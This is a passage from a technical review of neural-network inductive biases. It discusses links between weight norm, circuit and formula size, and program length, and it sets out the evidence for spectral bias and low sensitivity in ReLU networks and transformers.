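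Part of the conjecture is easy to support. If $a$ and $b$ are 0 or 1, then $\text{ReLU}(a+b-1)$ is AND, $1-\text{ReLU}(1-a-b)$ is OR, and $1-a$ is NOT. A circuit with $s$ gates therefore becomes a network with about $s$ units, plus extra units to carry values past layers that don't use them. Conversely, adding and multiplying fixed-precision numbers takes a limited number of gates, so a network with few connections gives a small circuit. The smallest network for a function is thus about as large as its smallest circuit.

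But the conjecture is about which functions networks are biased towards, and the networks people train are far from the smallest possible. A participant in the 2020 exchange pointed out that Gaussian random weights are almost never zero. A random network therefore uses nearly all its connections whatever function it computes, so a function with a small circuit need not occupy a large volume of weight space.

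The identity function, which Skalse gave in that exchange as a short program that networks learn badly, fits the conjecture well. According to him, a network trained to copy odd binary numbers does not reliably copy even ones. Every odd number ends in 1, so the training data fit both copying the last bit and always outputting 1 there. Copying every bit is the shorter program, because the alternative needs a special case for the last one. Circuit size doesn't favor copying, because each output bit has its own part of the circuit and a constant 1 needs no more gates than a copy. His other example, palindrome recognition, is harder to reconcile with the conjecture, because a circuit that can use XOR needs only $n$ gates to compare the $n/2$ pairs of bits and combine the answers. Skalse gave no measurements for either function.

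### Two-layer networks as formulas

*Characterising the Inductive Biases of Neural Networks on Boolean Data* (Mingard, Seier et al., 2025) reports an exact link between formula size and weight norm in a small, artificial family of networks. Mingard's doctoral thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (2025), gives the details.

The networks have $n$ input bits, one hidden layer of ReLU units and one output. Each first-layer weight is −1, 0 or 1, and each hidden unit's threshold term is 1 minus its number of +1 weights. The second layer switches each hidden unit on or off, and a final sign can negate the output.

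With these restrictions, every hidden unit computes an AND. A weight of 1 means that the variable must be 1, −1 means that it must be 0, and 0 means that it doesn't matter. The formula "($a$ and $b$) or (not $c$)" becomes

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad h_1 = \text{ReLU}(a + b - 1), \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(1 - c),$$

and the network outputs 1 when $h_1 + h_2 > 0$. On the input 110 both units give 1, so the output is 1. On 101 both give 0.

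Three variables appear in the formula, and the matrix has three non-zero entries. Each of these is 1 or −1, so the sum of the squared weights is also 3. The same holds for every formula, which gives

$$K_{DNF}(f) = \min_{W \text{ computes } f} \|W\|^2,$$

where $K_{DNF}(f)$ is the DNF length of $f$, with the option of negating the whole formula. The proof consists of reading the formula off the matrix, or the matrix off the formula.

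Networks correspond to formulas, and one function has many formulas. The example function outputs 0 only on the inputs 001, 011 and 101. One could also write the function by expressing each of these inputs as an AND of three variables, joining them with OR and negating the result. The corresponding network works like a look-up table and has nine non-zero first-layer weights instead of three, so a penalty on the weight norm favours the shorter formula.

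The architecture fixes the language before anyone measures $P(f)$, which meets the requirement set out in the previous section. However, Mingard and his co-authors chose the restrictions on the weights so that the correspondence would hold. Their result shows what a bias towards small formulas would look like, but it doesn't establish whether ordinary networks have one.

### Short formulas can still be improbable

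To obtain a prior, Mingard drew every first-layer weight uniformly from −1, 0 and 1 and chose the final sign by a coin toss. $10^8$ draws produced all but 631 of the 65,536 possible functions of four input bits. The constant functions came up most often, and functions that need long formulas were rare.

However, a short formula does not guarantee a high probability, and the exceptions become extreme with more input bits. Take seven input bits and 128 hidden units, the size Mingard used for training. A random AND is true on a given input with a probability of about $(2/3)^7$, or 6%, since each variable must be either absent or matched. With 128 of them, at least one is almost always true, and more than nine draws in ten give a constant function. The AND of all seven bits has a formula of length 7, but it appears only roughly once in 5,000 draws, because it requires a single input on which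 none of the 128 is true, together with the right final sign. Copying the first input bit has a formula of length 1, but its probability is about $3^{-128}$, or $10^{-61}$, because practically all 128 units must include that bit with the same sign.

Mingard's general results have the same pattern. Let $\alpha$ be the number of hidden units divided by $2^{n-1}$. For a function that outputs 1 on only $t$ inputs, $\log_2(1/P(f))$ is at most of order $\alpha\, t\,(4/3)^n$. For the parity of $k$ of the $n$ bits, it is of order $\alpha\, k\, 2^{n-1}$, which grows much faster with $n$. Mingard concludes that some functions of low complexity will also have low probability. So the random networks in this family, like the perceptrons in the previous section, mainly favour lopsided functions, and formula length is only loosely related to a function's probability.

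### What weight decay adds

Weight decay brings formula length in directly. Suppose the penalty multiplies the probability of each setting of the weights by $e^{-\lambda\|\theta\|^2}$, where $\lambda$ sets its strength. If the smallest-norm network for each function dominates the total, and the first layer accounts for most of the norm, then

$$P_\lambda(f \mid S) \propto e^{-\lambda K_{DNF}(f)}\, P_0(f \mid S),$$

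where $P_0(f \mid S)$ is the probability without weight decay. Each additional variable in the shortest formula lowers a function's probability by the same factor.

Mingard tested the effect on seven-bit functions. He trained the networks on 16, 32, 64 or 96 of the 128 inputs and averaged over ten random choices of training set. Gradient descent doesn't work on weights with only three possible values, so he used Metropolis–Hastings sampling, which proposes random changes to the weights and accepts or rejects each one based on how it changes the loss and the norm. The targets included the parity of $k$ of the seven bits, whose shortest formula has length $k2^{k-1}$. This length is 1 for $k=1$, 32 for $k=4$ and 448 for $k=7$, the maximum for any function of seven bits.

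Without weight decay, the networks eventually learned the parities up to $k=4$, but never did better than chance at $k=6$ or 7. With weight decay of $\lambda = 0.01$, they learned to copy one bit perfectly from 64 examples, and their accuracy improved for every $k$ up to 4. On the parity of four bits, a network with weight decay reached 100% accuracy on the unseen inputs, compared with 89% for one without it, and its first layer then contained exactly the eight ANDs of the shortest formula. For $k$ up to 4, the results with weight decay came close to those of an exhaustive search that always returns the shortest formula consistent with the data. A greedy algorithm that changes one weight at a time, which is closer to SGD than the sampler is, gave similar learning curves.

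Weight decay did not help with the longer parities. According to Mingard, the shortest formulas for these parities are too long for the penalty to make up for the parities' tiny prior probability. In some cases the penalty even favors a function other than the target. With 64 examples of seven-bit parity, one of the two labels occurs at most 32 times. Listing those inputs takes a formula of length at most 224, which is half the length of the formula for parity, so the shortest formula that fits the data computes a different function.

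One step in the derivation looks doubtful, because the penalty must be strong for the shortest formula to outweigh the far more numerous long ones. In the acceptance rule as Mingard states it, $\lambda = 0.01$ makes a zero weight only about 1% more probable than a non-zero one, which is far too weak a preference. The measured norms still fell sharply, so the penalty in the experiments was probably stronger than the formula suggests. The direction of the effect is clear, but we can't use its size to test the formula.

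Mingard also lists more general limits. The sampling becomes impractical when there are many input bits, and his algorithms do not reproduce everything SGD does with continuous weights. The restriction to two layers also matters, because functions such as parity need very long formulas, although small circuits can compute them if depth is not restricted.

### Circuits and residual networks

Jacot (2026), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, relates circuit size to networks much closer to those used in practice. These are residual networks with real-valued weights and any number of layers, where each layer adds a correction to a running list of numbers instead of replacing the list.

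A circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates cannot compute most real-valued functions exactly, so Jacot counts the gates needed to come within an error $\varepsilon$. He calls this number $C(f, \varepsilon)$ and studies functions for which

$$C(f,\varepsilon) \le c\,\varepsilon^{-\gamma}.$$

The rate $\gamma$ sets how quickly the number of gates can grow as the allowed error shrinks. With $\gamma = 3$, reducing the error to a tenth takes up to 1,000 times as many gates. For a given rate, the circuit norm $\|f\|_{M^\gamma}$ is the $\gamma$-th root of the smallest $c$ that works.

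A rate of $\gamma = 2$ matches that of Monte Carlo methods, which estimate an average by random sampling. Their error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so an error of $\varepsilon$ takes about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ samples. Jacot calls the range $\gamma > 2$ "harder than Monte Carlo" and proves that in this range the functions with small circuit norms form a nearly convex set. This means that if many functions each have circuits within some size limit, their average has circuits within a constant multiple of that limit, however many functions there are. This is surprising because the average would seem to need a separate circuit for each function.

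The proof avoids that by sampling at several levels of precision. Let level $k$ approximate a function to within $2^{-k}$, at a cost of about $2^{\gamma k}$ gates. Moving from one level to the next changes the answer by only about $2^{-k}$, so to estimate the average change to within $\varepsilon$ one needs only about $(2^{-k}/\varepsilon)^2$ randomly chosen functions from the collection. The level then costs

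$$\left(\frac{2^{-k}}{\varepsilon}\right)^{2} \cdot 2^{\gamma k} = \varepsilon^{-2}\, 2^{(\gamma-2)k}$$

gates. If $\gamma > 2$, the cost rises from level to level, and the last one, where $2^{-k}$ is about $\varepsilon$, dominates. Its cost is $\varepsilon^{-\gamma}$, the same as for a single function. If $\gamma < 2$, the roughest level dominates at $\varepsilon^{-2}$, which is over the budget. At least one random selection does as well as the average selection, so one can build that selection into an ordinary circuit with no randomness left.

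Nobody knows a much better way to find the smallest circuit for a function than brute-force search. Convexity matters here because a method that moves downhill in small steps cannot get stuck at a poor solution to a convex problem. Circuits are discrete, so one can't adjust them in small steps, and Jacot proposes residual networks as a continuous substitute.

For this he needs a measure of the weights that corresponds to circuit size. The simpler of his two candidates is

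$$R_{lin}(\theta) = \sum_i |\theta_i| \left\|\frac{\partial f_\theta}{\partial \theta_i}\right\|,$$

which counts each weight in proportion to its size and to how strongly the output responds to it. The reasoning behind it involves deleting weights at random. Set most of the weights to zero, scale up the rest so that each weight keeps its value on average, and delete the important ones less often. To a first approximation, about $R_{lin}^2/\varepsilon^2$ connections are enough to keep the error below $\varepsilon$. A network with small $R_{lin}$ can therefore shrink to a small network, and so to a small circuit, however large it was at the start. The rigorous version uses a more complicated measure $R(\theta)$, because the approximation ignores what happens when many deletions interact.

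The converse starts from a sequence of ever more precise circuits for $f$ and combines them into one residual network. Together the two directions give a sandwich. Apart from constants, small adjustments to the exponents, and differences in how the two sides count gates and measure error, it is

$$\|f\|_{M^{2\omega}} + \|f\|_{C^{1/\omega}} \;\lesssim\; \|f\|_{R^{\omega}} \;\lesssim\; \|f\|_{M^{\omega}} + \|f\|_{C^{1/\omega}}.$$

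The middle term is finite when networks can approximate $f$ to within $\varepsilon$ with $R(\theta)$ growing no faster than $\varepsilon^{1-\omega}$, for some $\omega > 1$. The rate is $\omega$ in the right term and $2\omega$ in the left, so turning a circuit into a network and back can square the number of gates. If the best circuit at some precision has 1,000 gates, minimising $R$ only guarantees a circuit with about a million gates.

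The other term on each side, $\|f\|_{C^{1/\omega}}$, measures smoothness. It is the smallest $c$ for which $|f(x)-f(y)| \le c\,|x-y|^{1/\omega}$ at all pairs of points. This term is infinite for a step function that jumps from 0 to 1, even though the function has a trivial circuit. A small norm thus requires both a small circuit and smoothness, so Jacot's theorem supports a measure that combines the two rather than circuit size alone. He suspects that the gap between $\omega$ and $2\omega$ arises because $R$ also restricts how abruptly the intermediate steps of the computation can vary.

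Jacot argues that the circuit part matters more for generalisation. With $N$ training examples, the guaranteed squared error falls as $N^{-2/(2+\gamma)}$ for functions with small circuits. For functions that are only smooth, with exponent $\alpha$ and $d$ input dimensions, it falls as $N^{-2\alpha/(2\alpha+d)}$. Halving the guaranteed error takes about six times as much data in the first case with $\gamma = 3$, but $2^{51}$ times as much in the second with $\alpha = 1$ and $d = 100$. Images have many more than 100 dimensions, yet networks learn from them, so something beyond this basic kind of smoothness must help.

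He also cites an older measurement in which the error of language models fell as $N^{-0.095}$. This implies a $\gamma$ of 18 or 19, far into the harder-than-Monte-Carlo range. The estimate is only rough, because the formula is for squared error and language models minimise a different loss.

### Programs and looped networks

In both these results, the network evaluates each layer once. Jacot expects the smallest circuit to be a poor guide for tasks whose running time is much longer than their description. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) studies networks that can repeat steps.

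His network is a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, in which each position in a text can use information from other positions. It runs the same block of layers repeatedly, adds one position to its working memory after each pass, and stops when a designated output becomes positive. All weights are multiples of a fixed step $\delta$ and stay below a fixed maximum. Given enough passes, such a network can simulate any computer program.

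For squared weights, Musat's theorem is

$$\min_{\theta \text{ computes } f} \frac{\|\theta\|^2}{\delta^2} \;\sim\; \frac{K(f)}{\log_2 K(f)},$$

where $\sim$ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as $K(f)$ grows. A function whose shortest program has a million bits would need a norm of about 50,000 in units of $\delta^2$, if a million is already large enough for the limit to be a good guide.

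Both halves of the proof rely on a non-zero weight contributing at least $\delta^2$ to the norm. To turn a network into a program, Musat removes the units that receive no input and lists the remaining non-zero weights. If there are $N$ of them, the weight matrices have at most about $N$ rows and $N$ columns. Recording how many non-zero weights each row contains takes only a few bits per weight, so most of the list's length comes from the column numbers, which take $\log_2 N$ bits each. The whole list is about $N \log_2 N$ bits long. Since $K(f)$ can't be much larger than that, $N$ must be at least about $K(f)/\log_2 K(f)$.

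Musat turns a program of $m$ bits into a network by encoding the program in the positions of the non-zero weights. He takes a square matrix with about $m/(\log_2 m)^2$ rows and makes about $m/\log_2 m$ of its entries non-zero. There are at least $2^m$ ways to place them, enough for every possible program of that length. A small set of additional weights scans the matrix entry by entry and copies the program into working memory, and a fixed part of the network then runs it. In the million-bit example, each non-zero weight stores about 20 bits, nearly all of them in its position rather than its value.

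Musat also concludes that if the training loss includes a weight penalty whose strength suits the complexity of the task, the function with the lowest total loss asymptotically compresses the training data as well as the best function under Solomonoff's prior. This would explain why small weights help so often. The paper is a preprint, and Musat states that language models helped construct the proofs and that the authors checked them.

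### What a loop changes

The relevant complexity in these theorems depends on how often a weight can act. In each, a small norm roughly means that the network needs few non-zero weights. In a two-layer or residual network, each weight acts once per input, so the number of weights needed grows with the number of steps. In a looped network, the same weights act on every pass. The number needed therefore depends on how many different instructions the function requires, and running for longer does not itself require more. For the function at the start of this section, increasing the applications of the rule from 1,000 to 1,000,000 multiplies the size of a feed-forward network by 1,000, but a looped network needs only a slightly larger counter.

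Ahvonen, Heiman and Kuusisto report a related result in *Descriptive Complexity for Neural Networks via Boolean Networks* for networks with any pattern of connections, including loops, and unlimited running time. The size of such a network and the size of an equivalent set of Boolean rules are polynomially related, meaning neither exceeds some fixed power of the other. Here too, size depends on how many rules there are, not on how long they run.

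A language model that writes out intermediate steps before answering also contains a loop, because each word it writes becomes part of the input for the next. Musat points to proofs that this makes a transformer as powerful as a general-purpose computer, even with fixed-precision weights, and he expects his theorem to extend to most architectures with that power. If it does, circuit size would be the natural measure for what such a model can compute in one pass, and program length for what it can compute over many passes. No experiment has tested this, and the theorem gives no reason to think that the trained weights come close to the minimum.

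### From the smallest norm to a trained network

No training method can reliably reach Musat's minimum, because such a method would also give close estimates of $K(f)$ for complex functions, which no algorithm can do. The shortest DNF for a function is computable, but finding it is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast general method. Jacot hopes to prove that gradient descent finds an approximately smallest circuit, but so far the sandwich has been proven for $R$, which is awkward to minimise, and not for the more convenient $R_{lin}$.

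Ordinary weight decay also differs from the penalties in these theorems. It penalizes the sum of squared weights, which doesn't track the number of non-zero weights when weights can be arbitrarily small. For example, ten weights of 0.1 add only a tenth as much to the sum as one weight of 1. Mingard and Musat exclude this case by fixing a minimum size for non-zero weights, and Jacot replaces the squares with a different measure. Jacot also cites earlier work on deep fully connected networks with the usual squares, where the norm mainly reflects a kind of rank, roughly the smallest number of values that an intermediate layer has to pass on. This result counts against Skalse's conjecture under ordinary weight decay, because the conjecture is about fully connected networks.

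A result about the smallest norm also doesn't determine how probable each function is. Musat considers looped networks of growing size whose weights are drawn independently from the same distribution. If the expected number of non-zero weights grows without limit, the chance of drawing a network with a small norm goes to zero. If it stays finite, almost all the networks never output anything. One could instead assign probabilities directly, lowering them by a constant factor for each unit of norm, but these probabilities would add up to infinity, because the number of functions that $N$ non-zero weights can express grows roughly as $2^{N\log_2 N}$, faster than any constant factor per weight can offset. Musat calls these findings preliminary and leaves open whether weights with an unlimited expected norm could still give a sensible prior over programs. For now, he thinks common weight priors,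 such as the Gaussian, are unlikely to produce a posterior like Solomonoff's.

An alternative is to build the preference for short programs into training. As Musat describes it, Shaw and colleagues (2026) construct codes for transformers whose lengths are asymptotically optimal, and choose a prior over the weights according to the algorithmic complexity of the function the weights compute. They also propose a training objective for finding low-complexity transformers. Their approach changes the training objective, whereas Musat's theorem concerns a penalty close to the one most networks are already trained with.

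## The case for smoothness and low sensitivity

Gradient descent fits the slowly varying part of a target first and the rapidly varying part much later. This is easy to observe during training, and the case for smoothness rests more on it than on theorems about the smallest norm.

"Varying" refers here to the function from inputs to outputs, not to the inputs themselves. As Xu, Zhang and colleagues explain in *Frequency Principle* (2019), a sharp edge in a photograph is a high frequency of the image. An image classifier has high frequencies if small changes to the pixels tend to change its answer.

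### Low frequencies first

In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) trained a ReLU network with six layers of 256 units on a sum of ten sine waves, with frequencies from 5 to 50 in steps of 5. The network fitted the waves from lowest frequency to highest, even when the highest-frequency wave had ten times the amplitude of the lowest. Rahaman and colleagues named this pattern spectral bias, and Xu and his co-authors, who found it independently, call it the frequency principle.

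ReLU networks favour low frequencies partly because of the shape of the functions they compute. Each network divides the input space into regions and is linear on each, and its graph has kinks but no jumps, which keeps the high frequencies weak. With $d$ input dimensions, the strength of the component at frequency $k$ falls as $k^{-(d+1)}$ in almost every direction, and as $k^{-2}$ in the directions where it falls most slowly. The size of these components can't exceed the number of regions times the steepest slope, and the steepest slope can't exceed the product of the layers' weight norms. Training increases those norms only gradually, so strong high-frequency components appear late. Each training step also changes the high-frequency components less than the low-frequency ones.

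Xu and colleagues prove a similar result for tanh networks with one hidden layer. When the weights are small, the error at the lower of two frequencies has the larger gradient for all but an exponentially small share of weight settings. *Theory of the Frequency Principle for General Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ma and colleagues, 2019) extends the theory to networks with many layers and to many activation functions, with separate theorems for the early, middle and late stages of training. By contrast, the Jacobi method, a classical iterative method for solving large systems of equations, removes high-frequency errors first.

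Nobody can compute the full Fourier transform of a function of 784 pixels, so tests on real images need a shortcut. Xu's group replaced each image's label with a weighted average of the labels of similar images. They treated this blurred label as the low-frequency part and what was left of the original label as the high-frequency part. On MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs), the error fell much faster in the low-frequency part than in the high-frequency part. Rahaman and colleagues instead added a wave to the MNIST labels. A low-frequency wave worsened the network's performance on clean data, but a high-frequency wave hardly affected its best score, because the network reached that score before it began to fit the wave.

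They also connected frequency to volume in parameter space. When they moved the trained weights a short distance in a random direction, the high-frequency components deteriorated much more than the low-frequency ones. High frequencies require finely tuned weights, which are rare. According to *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026), the volume of weights that can express frequency $k$ shrinks as $k^{-\Delta-1}$, where $\Delta$ lies between 1 and $d$ depending on the direction. This describes the prior over functions rather than training.

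### How long each frequency takes

In a very wide network the weights move so little during training that a linear model describes the process well. This is the kernel approximation. The error then splits into components that shrink independently, and after $t$ steps component $i$ has

$$(1 - \eta\lambda_i)^t$$

of its original size, where $\eta$ is the step size and $\lambda_i$ is a number, called an eigenvalue, that depends on the architecture and the distribution of the inputs. Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019), in *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies*, worked out the eigenvalues of a two-layer ReLU network for inputs spread evenly around a circle. The components are then ordinary waves, and for odd frequencies from 3 upwards

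$$\lambda_k = \frac{1}{\pi^2 k^2}.$$

Even frequencies follow nearly the same rule, so the time needed to learn a wave grows as the square of its frequency.

For $k = 5$ the eigenvalue is about 0.0041, so with $\eta = 1$, in suitable units, each step removes 0.4% of the remaining error, and 5% is left after about 740 steps. For $k = 15$ the eigenvalue is a ninth of that, and reaching 5% takes about 6,650 steps. At step 740, 72% of the error in the $k = 15$ wave remains.

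In experments with single waves on a circle, training time grew with the frequency $k$ as $k$ to a power between 1.94 and 2.15, including in networks with five and ten hidden layers. The formula fits mixtures of waves less well. A network trained on a mixture of frequencies 4 and 14 had fitted the lower-frequency wave after 50 epochs (passes through the data), but fitted the whole function only after about 22,000. The formula predicts a ratio of about 15 between the two times for equal accuracy. On a sphere with $d$ dimensions, the predicted time grows roughly as $k^d$.

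Models do not always learn low frequencies first, though. *Machine Learning from a Continuous Viewpoint* (2019) analyses a model whose eigenvalues rise with frequency up to a certain point and then fall. In one example, the wave with $k = 5$ converges before the one with $k = 1$. A later refinement, *General Frequency Principle for Linear Approximation Classes* (2026), distinguishes slow learning from low capacity. If a model can represent only a small part of a high-frequency target, its output at that frequency changes little throughout training, even if it learns that part quickly.

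### How many bits must change

For Boolean inputs, the natural counterpart of frequency is the number of bits one has to flip to change the answer. De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2018) calculated this number in *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions* for wide ReLU networks with Gaussian random weights. The networks take $n$ input bits coded as −1 and +1, and the sign of the output gives the answer.

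In the limit of infinite width, the outputs for any two inputs follow a joint Gaussian distribution, and their correlation depends only on the fraction of bits in which the inputs differ. If the output has variance $Q$, flipping one bit changes it by a random amount with variance at most about $4Q/n$. If successive changes were independent, $h$ random flips would change the output by an amount with variance $4hQ/n$. The change is typically too small to reverse the output's sign until this variance reaches $Q$, at $h = n/4$.

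That argument is a heuristic. The corresponding theorem proves that the average number of random flips needed grows in proportion to $n$, and simulations put it at about $n/3$. Choosing the most damaging bits is much quicker. The nearest input with a different answer lies at an average distance of at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{2\pi \ln n}}$$

for large $n$. With 784 bits, the size of a black-and-white MNIST image, this comes to about 4.3 well-chosen flips, compared with roughly 260 random ones.

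For a function drawn uniformly from all Boolean functions, the nearest input with a different answer is one bit flip away, and reaching a different answer by random flips takes two flips on average, however large $n$ is. This is because half of an input's neighbours have the opposite answer. The Gaussian approximation also implies that the random network has an average sensitivity of at most about $0.64\sqrt{n}$. For 784-bit inputs, this bound is about 18, compared with an average sensitivity of 392 for a uniformly random function.

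De Palma and colleagues add that some simple functions are unlikely. Parity has a short program, but its probability is exponentially small in $n$ because flipping any single input bit changes its output. They argue that insensitivity to the input also explains why Valle Pérez and colleagues found compressible truth tables. If so, description length tracks $P(f)$ only where short descriptions coincide with smoothness.

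The result is less robust for tanh units. The two quantities grow with $n$ in the same way, but the constant factors can be exponentially small in the number of layers. This fits the chaotic regime described earlier, in which deep tanh networks with large weights lose their bias.

Training can also override the bias. If a network is trained to copy the last bit of its input, flipping that bit always changes its answer. The bias partly survived training on a more natural task. De Palma's group trained 400 networks to tell odd digits from even ones in MNIST, with 98.8% accuracy on test images. Random bit strings were still about 4.3 flips from a different answer, as in an untrained network. In a related set of 20 networks, correctly classified test images were on average 10.5 flips from a different answer, compared with 2.3 for misclassified ones.

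### Which components make random networks smooth

The contrast between ReLU and tanh raises the question of how far the bias belongs to networks in general. Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, drew random weights for many architectures with two real-valued inputs and evaluated each network on a 64 × 64 grid. This turns every function into a greyscale picture, whose complexity they measured in three ways. The first is the average frequency of the picture, with each frequency weighted by its strength:

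$$C_{Fourier}(f) = \frac{\sum_k |\tilde f(k)|\,\|k\|}{\sum_k |\tilde f(k)|},$$

where $\tilde f(k)$ is the Fourier coefficient at frequency $k$. The second takes the same kind of average over the orders of Chebyshev polynomials, a standard set of polynomials that oscillate more as their order rises. For compressibility, the supplement to *Neural Redshift* describes rounding the outputs to ten levels, reading the grid column by column and counting the entries in the dictionary that a Lempel-Ziv compressor builds.

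ReLU networks computed functions of low complexity at every depth from one to six layers, and multiplying the weights by up to ten made no difference. With tanh, Gaussian or sine activations, greater depth and larger weights greatly increased complexity. Layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside a layer to a fixed mean and spread, almost eliminated the effect of weight size. Residual connections lowered complexity for all activations, multiplying internal signals together raised it, and width had no effect.

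Teney's group also built a network with no preference for any frequency, a sum of sine waves whose strengths are the trainable weights. It fitted the training data perfectly, but its predictions on other inputs looked random. Simplicity bias therefore comes from particular design choices, and the popular ones happen to favour it.

The effect of depth may differ after training begins. *Deep frequency principle towards understanding why deeper learning is faster* (2020) examines the function that remains for the last hidden layer to fit. In deeper networks, low frequencies dominate this function more, even when the overall target is parity.

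On random networks the three measures rose and fell together, so these results alone don't show whether the bias is toward smoothness or compressibility. A training experiment by Teney and colleagues separates the two better. The inputs were lists of whole numbers from 0 to 15, and the correct answer was 1 if their sum, divided by $M$, left a remainder of at most $M/2$. As $M$ decreases from 10 to 7 to 4, the answer alternates faster, but only one constant changes in a program that computes it. $M = 4$ should be the easiest case for a circuit that takes the numbers in binary, because only the last two bits of each number matter. A ReLU network could fit the training data in all three versions but generalised only for $M = 10$.

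The difficulty therefore increased with frequency. The comparison with circuit size is imperfect because the network received each number as a single value and would have had to extract the last two bits itself. This problem does not affect the comparison with program length. Some networks with other activations solved the higher-frequency versions once the researchers multiplied the input to each activation by a suitable constant, and the best constant grew with the target's frequency. Others failed whatever the constant. Teney and his co-authors conclude that none of their measures fully captures an architecture's bias.

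They also generated text from untrained copies of GPT-2, a transformer language model. The output was already fairly repetitive, more so with ReLU activations and less so with tanh or sine activations.

### Why sensitive transformers are fragile

In a transformer, each position takes a weighted average of information from the others. With $n$ positions, one input bit typically contributes about $1/n$ of that average, so a transformer must amplify tiny differences to compute a function that depends on every bit. Layer normalisation can do this, because when the values at one position nearly cancel, dividing them by their small spread magnifies whatever difference is left. Researchers have used this method in a transformer they constructed by hand to compute parity, but they could not get SGD to find the same solution.

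Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, calculated how much amplification a function needs. For each input $x$, let $B(x)$ be the product, over the layers, of the largest amplification factor in each. Then

$$C \cdot \mathbb{E}\left[B(x)^2\right] \ge \frac{AS(f)}{\sqrt{n \log n}} - \frac{H}{n},$$

where $C$ grows with the size of the weights and $H$ is the number of attention heads, the units that do the averaging. For parity, $AS(f) = n$, so the right-hand side grows almost as $\sqrt{n}$, and either the weights or the amplification must grow with it. For majority, whose average sensitivity grows only as $\sqrt{n}$, the bound doesn't force any growth.

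Large amplification makes a network fragile. A small random change to the weights spoils the near-cancellation, the amplification collapses, and most of the sensitivity disappears with it. Hahn and Rofin measure this as sharpness, the average squared change in the output after a tiny random change to the weights. For a Boolean function on long inputs, the sharpness is at least about

$$\frac{AS(f)}{n},$$

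apart from a correction that is exponentially small in the network's width. This holds however tiny the change to the weights, provided the inputs are long enough. With outputs of −1 and +1, parity has a sharpness of at least 1, the same as if the disturbed network always output 0. For functions whose sensitivity grows more slowly than $n$, the bound tends to zero.

Transformers that compute sensitive functions therefore occupy very little volume in parameter space. Hahn and Rofin report that Bhattamishra and colleagues had already found low average sensitivity in transformers with random weights, lower than in recurrent networks, which read their input one step at a time. Bhattamishra's group also found that trained transformers complete a partly known function in a low-sensitivity way.

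Hahn and Rofin repeated the second finding with random functions of ten bits. They trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 examples, then used them to label all 1,024 possible inputs. The completed functions were less sensitive than the originals, and the difference was largest with the fewest examples. The researchers then trained new transformers on the full tables of the original and completed functions, and the solutions for the completed functions were less sharp. In another test, with inputs of 4 to 30 bits, sharpness increased steadily with input length for parity. For majority and for copying the first bit, it was orders of magnitude lower and barely increased.

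Program length does not predict this pattern. Parity has a simple program even in RASP, a programming language for describing what transformers can compute. Parity becomes easy when a transformer writes out the running result after each bit, because each step then depends only on the previous result and one new bit. Sharpness stayed low in this setting even for inputs of around 300 bits. With intermediate steps, the sensitivity of each step matters rather than that of the whole function, just as program length replaces circuit size as the relevant measure when a network can loop.

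The theorems apply only to very long inputs, to functions with a single output, and to transformers in which every position can attend to every other, unlike most language models. They also describe the loss near a solution, not how training reaches it. They therefore imply that SGD avoids sensitive functions only if SGD tends to find flat regions, an assumption with some independent support.

### Between the data points and beyond them

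The evidence for smoothness is good in interpolation, where the commenter in the 2020 exchange expected it to help. Basri and colleagues trained a deep network on points from a curve with a stretch of data missing. The network filled the gap with a slow wave rather than joining the two ends directly, because the direct route would have contained some high frequencies. A bias toward low frequencies explains the wave, which a vague preference for simple curves would not.

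Smoothness determines much less about a network's outputs away from the data. Rahaman and colleagues trained two networks, differing only in their initial weights, to classify points on a flower-shaped curve in the plane. Both classified points on the curve almost perfectly, but their outputs differed significantly elsewhere in the plane.

Hahn and Rofin's theory provides a partial answer. A flat solution limits the function's average sensitivity over all inputs, including those far from the training data, even if no two training inputs differ in just one bit. The theory also fits how transformers perform on inputs longer than those in training. They typically do well on majority but fail on parity, where even the slightest error in the weights eventually makes the answer wrong as inputs get longer.

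But low sensitivity cannot explain why the network keeps computing majority on longer strings. A function could compute majority on strings of up to 30 bits and always output 1 on longer ones. It would fit all the shorter data and be less sensitive than majority on the longer strings, so a pure preference for low sensitivity would favour it, even though majority has the shorter description. The best defence of smoothness is that a transformer applies the same weights at every length, which makes a sudden change of rule at 30 bits hard to express, but this defence depends on the architecture as well as on smoothness.

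### Too many smooth functions

The other major objection is that in many dimensions, too many functions are smooth for smoothness to determine which one a network learns. A polynomial of degree 2 in 784 bits has 307,721 coefficients, while MNIST has only 60,000 training images, so even a network limited to degree 2 could fit the labels in countless ways. Jacot's comparison of error rates supports the same objection for continuous inputs.

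The usual reply is that real data do not fill the input space. Images of digits with 784 pixels lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions, and the important quantity is how quickly the labels change along that surface. Xu and colleagues found that low frequencies dominate the labels of MNIST and CIFAR-10 in the directions they examined. If the target is a low-frequency function and training finds the low-frequency part first, we should expect the network to generalise well.

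The flower experiment complicates this reply, because frequency along the data can differ from frequency in the input space. When a curve winds back and forth, a function that varies slowly across the plane can vary quickly along the curve. Rahaman and his co-authors placed the data on a flower-shaped curve with up to 20 petals and found that more petals made the same rapidly alternating labels easier to learn. The network's bias concerns variation in the input space. Whether this bias makes a task easy depends on how the data are arranged in that space, which a smoothness score for the labels alone cannot take into account.

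A more precise reply is to stop treating all smooth functions as equal. In the kernel approximation, each component has its own eigenvalue, and *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2022) notes that spectral bias works much like a penalty on rough functions. If the function's component $i$ has size $\alpha_i$, the penalty is

$$\sum_i \frac{\alpha_i^2}{\lambda_i}.$$

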